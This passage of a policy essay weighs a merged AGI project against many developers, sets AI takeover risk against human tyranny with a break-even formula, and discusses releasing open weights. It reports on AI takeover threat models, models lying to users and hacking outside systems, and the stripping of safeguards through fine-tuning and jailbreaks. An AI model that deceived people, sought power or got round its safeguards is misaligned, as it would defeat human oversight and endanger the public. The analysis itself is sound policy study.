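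The design makes abuse harder but keeps a single point of control, because the pre-training project would still have the most capable models first. In one version, it could also train AI agents to do its own research, giving its managers a skilled workforce that nobody else had. Auditors would have to make sure that the project did nothing more with its models, and somebody would have to prevent it from favouring one company over another. Companies might also start racing in the later stages of training if they found ways to make models much more capable there.

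Legislators could have lawyers look for loopholes in any of these designs and have engineers try to defeat the kill switches. Such tests can reveal bad checks before a vote, but they can't show that the checks that pass would restrain people with superintelligence to help them, because nobody can test that until the project has succeeded.

### What Washington is actually considering

A careful design matters only if someone might adopt it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. People are now discussing nationalization. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions it as a possible response to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has been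 warning other technology executives for six months that the government will nationalize their companies.

Official steps have been smaller. In June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has his own plan to collect shares in AI companies through a tax. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It must describe AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility within 120 days, by the start of February 2027 (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump hasn't explained what powers it will have or who will oversee it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

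None of these steps would merge the companies. The Cairo Review calls the trend "soft nationalization", in which laboratories stay in private hands but the government gains a growing say over their models. This could combine disadvantages of having one project and having many. If the government owned shares in three competing companies, the companies might keep racing each other while becoming less willing to refuse its requests. The effect would depend largely on whether the shares came with votes and who cast them.

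A legislator who would support MacAskill's project might oppose any merger that Congress was likely to pass. She also has to compare that merger with the present alternative, which is a voluntary commitment, rather than with an ideal set of regulated companies. She can get a fairly good idea of which versions are available by reading the bills and counting votes, though a crisis could quickly change them.

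### If a merger is coming anyway

Some people support a centralized project because they think one is inevitable. That belief can't make a harmful merger beneficial. But if they are right, legislators can't choose between one project and many, so answers about China, security or regulation can't improve that choice. Legislators would still have to decide what kind of project to create and when. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a merger is certain, it is better to work on a good version early.

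They aren't convinced that a single project is inevitable. One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The advocates of national laboratories doubt that even the present companies can stay profitable, since a new model loses its value within months. Investors have been more optimistic. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion while OpenAI sought at least $30 billion in private funding. If the money ran out, there would be fewer developers, though probably more than one.

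Another argument is that the first company to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously but think that outside oversight and compulsory sharing of the leader's models could make it very unlikely. A third argument is that the government will take over for reasons of national security. They answer that the government can get what it needs through contracts and partnerships, as it does with weapons manufacturers. Events in 2026 support them so far. According to the Cairo Review, the United States isn't close to a formal takeover, and one would raise difficult questions about compensation, competition law and the constitution.

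It also describes what could change that, including a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials discovered too late, and a Chinese breakthrough. A government that merged the companies then would be in a hurry. MacAskill is more confident that someone should work out a good design for a single project in advance than that anyone should use it.

The legislators' vote might matter only some of the time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the president will merge the companies whatever the legislature decides. Learning whether the checks would hold is then worth 0.7 points, a fifth of the 3.5 points it was worth when the choice was entirely theirs. Raising the chance that the checks hold from 50% to 60% would be worth more. It wouldn't change their vote, but it would lower the expected risk by 2.4 points whenever there was a single project, or by about 1.9 points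 overall.

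## How does the risk of AI takeover weigh against human tyranny?

So far the legislators have assumed that AI takeover and AI-enabled power concentration are equally bad. Their vote on a merger depends on that assumption, and other votes may too. Policies that spread power often encourage racing and put dangerous tools in more hands, while policies that restrain racing and misuse often leave fewer people in charge. A legislator who changed her mind about which catastrophe is worse might have to switch sides on several bills at once. ("Tyranny" below is short for AI-enabled power concentration, even though a sole ruler might turn out to be kind.)

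### The break-even rule

Suppose takeover is $k$ times as bad as tyranny. Let $t$ be the probability of takeover and $c$ the probability of tyranny, each with many developers or with one project. Counting one tyranny as one unit of harm, the expected harm of a policy is $kt + c$. One project does less harm than many developers when

$$k\,(t_{\text{many}}-t_{\text{one}}) \;>\; c_{\text{one}}-c_{\text{many}}.$$

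The legislators should centralize if the fall in the probability of AI takeover, multiplied by how many times worse takeover is than tyranny, exceeds the rise in the probability of tyranny. In their example, a merger lowers the probability of takeover by 5 percentage points and raises the probability of tyranny by 10, so they should merge if takeover is more than twice as bad as tyranny.

The rule depends only on how much a decision changes each risk. A legislator who expects a merger to cut the risk of takeover from 60% to 55% should vote the same way as one who expects it to cut the risk from 6% to 1%, provided they agree about $k$ and about how much the merger would change the risk of tyranny.

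Every policy that lowers the risk of AI takeover but raises the risk of human tyranny, or the reverse, has its own break-even point. The figures in this table are invented, except those in the first row, which are the legislators' own.

| Policy | Change in takeover risk | Change in tyranny risk | Worth doing if takeover is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the developers | −5 points | +10 points | more than 2 times as bad |
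| Help smaller democracies build advanced AI | +2 points | −6 points | less than 3 times as bad |
| Fund research on making AI obey its developers | −4 points | +1 point | more than a quarter as bad |
| Audit models for hidden goals | −1 point | −1 point | any number of times as bad |

Someone who thinks AI takeover and human tyranny are equally bad should reject the merger and help the smaller democracies. If she thinks takeover is two and a half times as bad, she should support everything in the table. If she thinks it is four times as bad, she should support the merger and oppose helping the smaller democracies.

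*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that obedient AI makes a better tool for a would-be dictator, who couldn't carry out a plan with AI that ignored his instructions. This explains the third row, which may look odd because most people regard obedient AI as simply safer. 80,000 Hours similarly expects people who want power to hesitate if their AI might turn on them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse but others needn't, so the size of the trade-off is an empirical question for each technique.

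The value of $k$ also affects which questions are worth studying. If the checks on a single project would hold (crux B), the project lowers both risks in the example, and the legislators should want it whatever $k$ is. If the checks would fail, the project raises the risk of tyranny by 22 points, which is acceptable only if takeover is more than 4.4 times as bad as tyranny. A legislator who thinks takeover is five times as bad would vote for the project either way, so studying the checks couldn't change her vote.

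### Does the overall chance of takeover matter?

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They doubt that AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but say they haven't modelled the trade-off. One reader objected that the note's conclusion depends entirely on the low estimate, because concentrated power only matters if humans still control the AI.

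The break-even rule doesn't fully answer this objection. The overall levels of risk cancel out of the rule, but they still limit how large the changes can be. A merger can't remove more takeover risk than there is, and if AI seizes control in most futures, few are left in which a human could become a tyrant.

The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that a merger always removes a quarter of the takeover risk. It also assumes that when humans keep control, tyranny follows as often as in the original example, about one time in eight with many developers and just under one in four with a single project.

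| Takeover risk with many developers | Fall if they merge | Rise in tyranny risk | Merge if takeover is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 10.6 points | 5.3 times as bad |
| 20% | 5 points | 10 points | 2 times as bad |
| 40% | 10 points | 9 points | 0.9 times as bad |
| 70% | 17.5 points | 7.4 points | 0.4 times as bad |

On these assumptions the critic is largely right. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 8% needs to think takeover is far worse than tyranny to support a merger, while someone who puts it at 40% can support one even if she thinks tyranny is slightly worse.

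The reply to the critic was that a merger might not reduce the takeover risk. It might increase the risk by intensifying the race with China. In that case, no value of $k$ would justify the merger, and a high estimate of the risk would be a reason to oppose it.

Davidson also argues that each extra developer is another chance to find a way of building a safe system, as well as another chance to build a misaligned one. Other developers could then copy the safe method, or regulators could require them to use it. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expects this to hold for the next few years but thinks it could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that would end the world.

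Davidson and his critic later became slightly more pessimistic about competition, after several companies released models that lied to users, and customers, including the critic, chose them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. If he is right, the legislators' choice between many developers and one leaves out the best option.

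Some people think there is no takeover risk for a merger to reduce. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, identifies eight speakers who regard AI as a tool without a will of its own and think any danger to civilization comes from the humans who use it. For them, the left side of the break-even rule is zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that companies have strong incentives to build AI that pursues goals, and that power helps with almost any goal. Even if specialized methods served an AI better than seizing power, they argue, a sufficiently capable AI could do both, and disempowering humanity might take it little effort. They describe their argument as credible but don't claim to have established it.

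### Would an AI ruler be worse than a human one?

It helps to put both outcomes on one scale. Let a good future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0, and let $V_T$ and $V_C$ be the expected value of the future after a takeover and under a tyranny. Then

$$k=\frac{1-V_T}{1-V_C}.$$

If an AI takeover leaves nothing of value, it is more than twice as bad as a human tyranny only if the tyranny keeps more than half the value of a good future. Takeover could even be less bad than tyranny ($k < 1$) if AI rulers would create something worthwhile, or if a human ruler would make the future worse than one with nothing of value.

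In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. He starts with how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers choose what to reward in an AI and can watch nearly everything it does. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

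The relevant comparison, though, is between an AI that would seize power and a human who would. If an AI seizes power, its training has clearly gone wrong, but perhaps only in teaching it to defer to humans, so its values may still be fairly good. A human who seizes power is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and may also be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI ruler to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

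One weakness Davidson sees in his argument is that it extrapolates from models trained largely to be helpful, harmless and honest. Future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and an AI with the resulting drives might fill the universe with things nobody would value. OpenAI's models have since hacked outside systems, which makes it harder to assume that good conduct in conversation will carry over to everything else an AI does.

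On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that AI takeover would be worse. They said that training often gives AI systems goals quite different from the intended ones, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, whereas hardly any competent human wants everybody dead. They added that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to be feared, and that survivors might one day improve their situation. Another commenter doubted that a ruler's desire for other people would protect anyone, because the ruler might find AI companions funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans and replace us with them. One reader said Davidson's arguments had left him thinking that human takeover would be better in expectation.

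When the legislators use the rule, they need to compare the particular takeovers a merger would prevent with the particular tyrannies it would cause, and either may differ from the average. If better safety work is only just enough to prevent a takeover, the AI it stopped had probably picked up some human values, so that takeover would have been less bad than most. The extra tyrannies would be under whoever was likely to run the project, so a legislator might reasonably use one value of $k$ for a project under a president she distrusts and another for a project run by a coalition of democracies.

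### What would a sole ruler do?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't automatically a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how that power becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it. On the second point, 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would fail against a fully automated regime, and that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. The harm would then depend mainly on what the dictator wanted.

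Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate this question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* Herd argues that power corrupted past rulers because they had to compete for it and feared torture or death if they lost it. Their advisers also lied to them. In Herd's view, a ruler with superintelligent AI and no rivals would be safe, could ask for the truth at any time, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd thinks most people have more goodwill than malice, and so expects a secure ruler to become better over the centuries.

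His opponent replies that King Leopold II was good to Belgians while he was horrific to the Congolese, which suggests that rulers treat less powerful people worse. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need people to collect. But that ruler may also see no reason to keep humans around, and might prefer an AI that flatters him. He could also impose his religion or ideology on everyone. *Alignment to evil* adds that a dictator could come to care about fewer beings over time.

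The historical evidence is weak on both sides, because no ruler has ever had this kind of security. Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom, and he says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd estimates a 90–99% chance that a sole ruler would produce good or very good results, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. That range is wide enough to reverse the legislators' choice. Suppose the good results are worth 0.8 on the scale above, the very bad ones involve so much torture that they are worth −10, and a takeover is worth 0. The legislators should then merge if the chance of very bad results is 1%, which makes $k$ about 3.2, but not if it is 10%, which makes $k$ about 0.8. Herd prefers one ruler to widespread control of superintelligent AI, partly because each additional developer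 might build a misaligned system. He says he would be undecided if severe misalignment weren't a concern, and that not building such AI yet would be safer than either.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* makes a similar argument about a ruler its author considers a pretty bad man. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if he knew more and had thought for longer.) The author argues that Putin has friends and a sense of beauty, and that if he no longer had to fight to keep power, he would probably choose a universe full of happy people over an empty one. The author is more than 90% confident of this. A commenter thinks carrying out Putin's CEV would be worse than extinction, because many people enjoy terrorizing others and might still want to after reflection. He adds that a selfish ruler might care only about a small area around himself and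 leave the rest of the universe unused.

Even a kind ruler might waste most of the future's value. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a case in which most people care little about distant galaxies, but one person in 10,000 would fill them with flourishing lives and another one in 10,000 would use them for something incompatible, such as copies of himself. These two types divide the distant galaxies between them. A single ruler chosen at random would then achieve an expected 0.01% of the possible value, a hundred people sharing power about 1%, and ten thousand about 43%. If most of the future's value lies in distant galaxies, tyranny on these figures loses nearly as much as extinction does, which puts $k$ close to 1.

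Having more powerholders also raises the risk that one of them is willing and able to destroy everything. With that risk included, the best number of powerholders in the model is about 10,000, and in other versions it is up to a million. These numbers depend on guesses about how common each type of person is. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, which members of a junta wouldn't. The results still suggest that a coup by a few people could lose far more than an unequal society in which a million owners shared power.

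### War, misuse and the scramble for power

A merger might also reduce dangers other than takeover. 80,000 Hours gives two examples besides reduced racing, which the legislators' figures already include. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one actor had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it much harder to use AI to make biological weapons.

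The legislators can include these risks by adding the change in each to the rule, weighted by how bad the outcome would be. If a merger also lowered the chance of a catastrophic war or attack by 2 percentage points, and they considered such an event as bad as tyranny, they should merge when takeover is more than 1.6 times as bad as tyranny, instead of twice as bad.

One of 80,000 Hours' three replies is that there are other ways to manage these risks, including domestic regulation, international agreements and better alignment research. This weakens the case for a merger because the legislators should compare it with the best alternative. If regulation cut the takeover risk with many developers from 20% to 16%, merging would lower it by only one more percentage point, and takeover would have to be more than ten times as bad as human tyranny to justify merging.

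Another reply is that a world with one ruler may be peaceful, but the legislators must also count the wars that could happen on the way there. A country that expected its rival to gain permanent control might attack first or take reckless risks with its own AI. If, because of such reactions, concentrating power raised the chance of a catastrophic war by 3 points instead of lowering it by 2, the break-even ratio would be 2.6.

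The remaining reply is that many measures reduce several risks at once. Audits for secret loyalties can also expose a model that pursues goals of its own. Wider access can narrow differences in power and let more people use AI for defence, though only if good safeguards prevent misuse. These are good reasons to adopt such measures, but they may not settle whether to merge. If audits reduced all the risks in the original example by a fifth, a merger would lower the takeover risk by 4 points and raise the tyranny risk by 8, so the legislators would still need to think takeover more than twice as bad as tyranny to favour it.

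80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentrated power would make the other dangers from AI better or worse overall.

### What could evidence settle?

Researchers can study how training shapes AI systems' goals. Davidson suggests supplementing a programming model's solitary, automatically scored tasks with training in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and graders would sometimes assess its conduct. He expects this to make the model kinder and less likely to seek power. Experiments could compare models trained with and without the simulated company, though a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently once it could take over. Strong evidence that ordinary training produces scheming AI would raise most estimates of takeover risk, but Davidson thinks it would also persuade every developer to do much more to prevent a takeover.

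What people with secure, unlimited power would want is a factual question, but nobody can run the experiment. A survey could inform one part of the argument about Putin. Its author believes that hardly anyone, after reflection, would choose to keep false beliefs that affect what they'd do with the future, and he says his case would be weaker if many people would. Evidence about ordinary people would still be a poor guide to the few who might seize power.

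No experiment can show how much worse human extinction is than survival under a cruel ruler, or whether a flourishing civilization of AI systems would make up for our absence. People who agreed on every probability could still vote differently on the merger because they disagreed about these questions, or about whether an unused galaxy is a tragedy.

A legislator who is unsure how bad takeover is compared with tyranny can't safely average her guesses at $k$, because the result depends on which outcome she uses as the unit of harm. Suppose she gives even odds to takeover being four times as bad as tyranny and to its being a quarter as bad. If she counts tyranny as one unit, takeover averages 2.125 units and she should merge the developers. But if she counts takeover as one unit, tyranny averages 2.125 units and she should keep them separate. Measuring both against the value of a good future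 removes the contradiction, but people with different ethical views may not agree on what a good future is worth.

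## What would reverse the advice on open or closed weights?

In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the news rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would stop Americans from using their technology without a licence.

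On 24 July, about two dozen companies and organizations published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic in selling closed models, joined over the weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signers, but Anthropic was not among them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei published a reply on 27 July.

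### Where the two sides differ

Neither side wants a ban on open weights. The letter's signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Both sides want narrow legal remedies for improper distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without permission. The signers worry more that lawmakers will forbid ordinary distillation, while Amodei worries more about Chinese companies carrying out improper distillation on an industrial scale.

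Amodei reads the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejects both claims and thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case. The signers were a little more careful. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have, which might well be true even if attackers gained more from the same release.

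The signers and Amodei disagree about what to do while the uncertainty remains. The signers call restrictions premature and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass a mandatory safety test before release.

Almost everyone in this argument would profit from one answer or the other. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build on other people's models, want cheap ones. Anthropic would gain from a ban that it says it opposes. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but we can't tell from them which arguments are wrong.

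### What a restriction would have to achieve

Suppose the legislators must decide whether companies may release the weights of their most capable models. They expect releases to lower the chance of AI-enabled power concentration by 2 percentage points, because more people could use strong AI without anyone's permission. Releases would also raise the chance of a catastrophic attack, by 5 points if attackers have the advantage and by 1 point if defenders can keep up. The legislators consider the two catastrophes equally bad. A restriction would also mean less research and business, which they consider as bad as a 0.7-point increase in the chance of either catastrophe.

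The next table gives the net benefit of restricting release, in percentage points of risk. In the second row, four-fifths of both effects would occur anyway because foreign developers release their own models.

| | Attackers gain more | Defenders keep up |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable foreign models | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| Foreign models have 80% of the effect anyway | −0.1 | −0.9 |

In the first row, legislators who think the two answers about the attacker-defender balance are equally likely should restrict release, with an expected benefit of 0.3 points. Learning the balance before they vote would add another 0.85 points, so it is a strong crux. In the second row, the answer to a different question has already settled the vote. Legislators should allow release whatever the balance is, so learning it would add nothing, even though it is the most famous question in this debate.

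### Who gains more from a hacking tool?

In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same skill, which is finding flaws in software. The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from the browser Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after Mozilla got access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the stronger model and the engineers' better techniques for using it.

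But Mythos Preview was a closed model, and Anthropic gave it to a handful of partners first. The Firefox result is a good argument for giving defenders strong AI, though a weak one for giving it to everyone at the same time.

The case that attackers have the advantage rests on the delay between a fix's publication and its installation. When a company publishes a fix, anyone can study it to work out what was broken and attack people who haven't updated yet. This used to require scarce experts. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that took full control of the machine. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI got a similar result from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3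 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Mozilla can respond by shipping fixes sooner, but a hospital with ten-year-old equipment can't do much because it may have no fix to install. So the balance probably differs among defenders, and a wide release could make the best-run organizations safer while making the worst-run ones easier targets.

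Anecdotes suggest that open models help both attackers and defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who says that hackers on Russian-language forums are discussing how easily they can get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the previous version. It also reports that the company Graphistry would recommend GLM-5.2 for cybersecurity work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, states that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many incidents of misuse. Nobody has counted the attacks that open models prevented, so these reports can't show whether attackers or defenders gained more.

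The cyber evidence favours release if defenders can usually fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and otherwise favours restriction, or at least delay. The evidence so far suggests that the order in which people get a model matters a great deal, perhaps more than whether they all get it eventually.

### Is biology different?

As an example of an imbalance, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. A defence would take years at best, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight, the way a software company can send a fix to a billion computers.

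The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that, in the relevant science, models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Bengio and colleagues add that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on the models with such abilities that developers distribute.

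These tests measure what a model knows, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. Bengio and colleagues still list as a research priority studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. So the evidence that defence is slow is much stronger than the evidence on how much easier AI makes an attack. A legislator might reasonably restrict biological capabilities anyway, since a small rise in the chance of a pandemic weapon could outweigh all other considerations. She could still favour releasing a model whose only dangerous skill was hacking.

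### Can developers take the dangerous parts out?

Her position works only if someone can separate a model's biological skills from the rest and keep them out after release. The other claim that Amodei rejects, about safeguards, is relevant here.

Users can remove most safeguards once a model's weights are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can switch off an external filter on the model's inputs or outputs. Training a model to refuse harmful requests works a little better, but users can undo it with further training (fine-tuning), and they have already made thousands of open text models with the safeguards disabled. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have also worked poorly. In one case, researchers recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few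 as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering the training data is more durable, because prompts can't elicit knowledge a model never learned. Several teams have used filters to substantially reduce models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and one multi-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so success seems to depend on the details. For hacking, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work, since attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

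Filtering training data works best in biology, the field where defence is slowest. If that holds for the largest models, legislators could decide to allow the release of models filtered for biology without knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in that field. It may not hold completely, because a user could still give a filtered model the missing papers and ask it to reason about them.

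The signers are right that open weights help people who study safety. AISI has a team whose work requires access to weights, and outsiders can inspect an open model for a secret loyalty that its developer wants to hide. Auditors with private access could do the same with a closed model if the company or the law let them. But open weights also make it easier to strip a model's safeguards. Amodei is right to object to "necessarily", and a legislator who wants outside scrutiny should ask whether it requires a public release.

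### Do weights or chips hold the power?

Anyone who supports open weights as a remedy for concentrated power must assume that having the weights gives people power. Amodei disputed this in an August 2026 post, which Ma (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources that go into building them. He said open weights are a bit better in this respect but mostly shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity and chips.

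Suppose a company releases a model as capable as a good engineer. A student with a rented server can run one copy, while a cloud company with a million chips can run an enormous number. If the aim is to automate an army, an economy or AI research, the number of copies matters, so the release does little to narrow the gap between the student and the cloud company. On this view, releasing weights spreads power less than supporters of open weights hope. Closing them also concentrates power less than those supporters fear, because the owners of the chips were already ahead.

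A shortage of computing power protects less against attacks, because one person planning one attack may need only a few copies of a model. The price wouldn't deter a criminal gang either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network, with each model processing 100 million tokens (fragments of text), costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, and about $85 with Anthropic's comparable closed models.

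The size of the largest open models still offers some protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that few people have the computing power and expertise to run and modify them, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group could remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

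In the legislators' example, suppose that chips are the real bottleneck, so release lowers the chance of power concentration by only half a point instead of two. If there are no comparable foreign models, restricting release is then 3.8 points better than releasing if attackers gain more, and only 0.2 points worse if defenders keep up. Learning that chips are the bottleneck would therefore move the advice a long way towards restriction, even though it isn't evidence about hackers or viruses.

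The government's restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 supports a good reply to Amodei, though. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. A month later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) found that businesses had become more interested in open models as a result.

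That kind of cutoff would not have worked on a customer who had already downloaded the weights. This matters for power grabs because many of the checks on a ruler, such as courts, newspapers and opposition parties, could do a lot with only a few copies of a good model that the ruler can't switch off.

How much open weights would help depends on which kind of power concentration someone fears. If the fear is that a company will outproduce everyone else, computing power is probably the bottleneck and open weights won't help much. If the fear is that officials will deny their critics the use of AI, open weights could help even if the critics own very few chips. The link between computing power and what AI can do is well established, but how much protection a few copies of a model would give is a guess.

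### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have measured how long open models take to reach the level of the best closed ones.

| Source | Published | Abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | Various | 3 to 12 months |
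| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so its newer figure is a clear improvement for open models. But AISI warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch AI's figure from October suggests that the gap in cyber abilities had not narrowed further. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, they found it the best open model so far on hacking tasks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

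The true gap may also be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from testers running the open models through outside providers that serve them badly. All these measurements leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, and a leader planning to seize power would presumably use its best model.

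When the gap between open and closed models is smaller, releasing weights gives more people more power but also more dangerous tools, so the length of the gap can't favour one side by itself. The legislators need to compare it with how long defenders take to prepare, since AISI sees the gap as time for people with the best closed models to fix things before everyone has similar abilities. Mozilla did more than a year's worth of fixes in a month, so six months might be plenty for Firefox, but a vaccine programme that takes years wouldn't be ready under any figure in the table.

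Someone who raises her estimate of the cyber gap from four months to seven should change her forecast of when criminals will get a given tool. She should change her vote only if the defenders she cares about need between four and seven months.

The gap also determines how well open models can limit a leading company's power. At the current pace, a six-month lag leaves users of open models fairly close behind, but in an intelligence explosion it could matter as much for them as for a rival company equally far behind. A legislator who expects an intelligence explosion should therefore rely less on open weights to limit that power, unless something also shortens the lag.

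### Does it matter if other countries keep releasing?

The leading open models in these tests come from China. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored nearly 152 in spring 2026, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 141. Forbidding American companies to release another model like gpt-oss would not have hindered attackers, because they could download a better one from China. A restriction on American releases would matter if an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

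The proposal that prompted the letter would instead have limited what American businesses could use, and Amodei's objection to it is convincing. The people likely to commit cyberattacks or make biological weapons are not legitimate American businesses, so a ban would do almost nothing about misuse. It would also shield American AI companies from competitors that help to keep them in check, which could increase the concentration of power.

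Washington has since moved towards milder steps. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, say so on their websites. This might ease worries about relying on a foreign supplier, but hackers would not disclose their use.

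A government can do more by acting before the weights exist. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work once developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei names two chokepoints, advanced chips and large-scale distillation. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, and that controlling both would slow the arrival of strong models outside the reach of American law. If he is right, these controls would affect what attackers can download next year more than a ban on use would.

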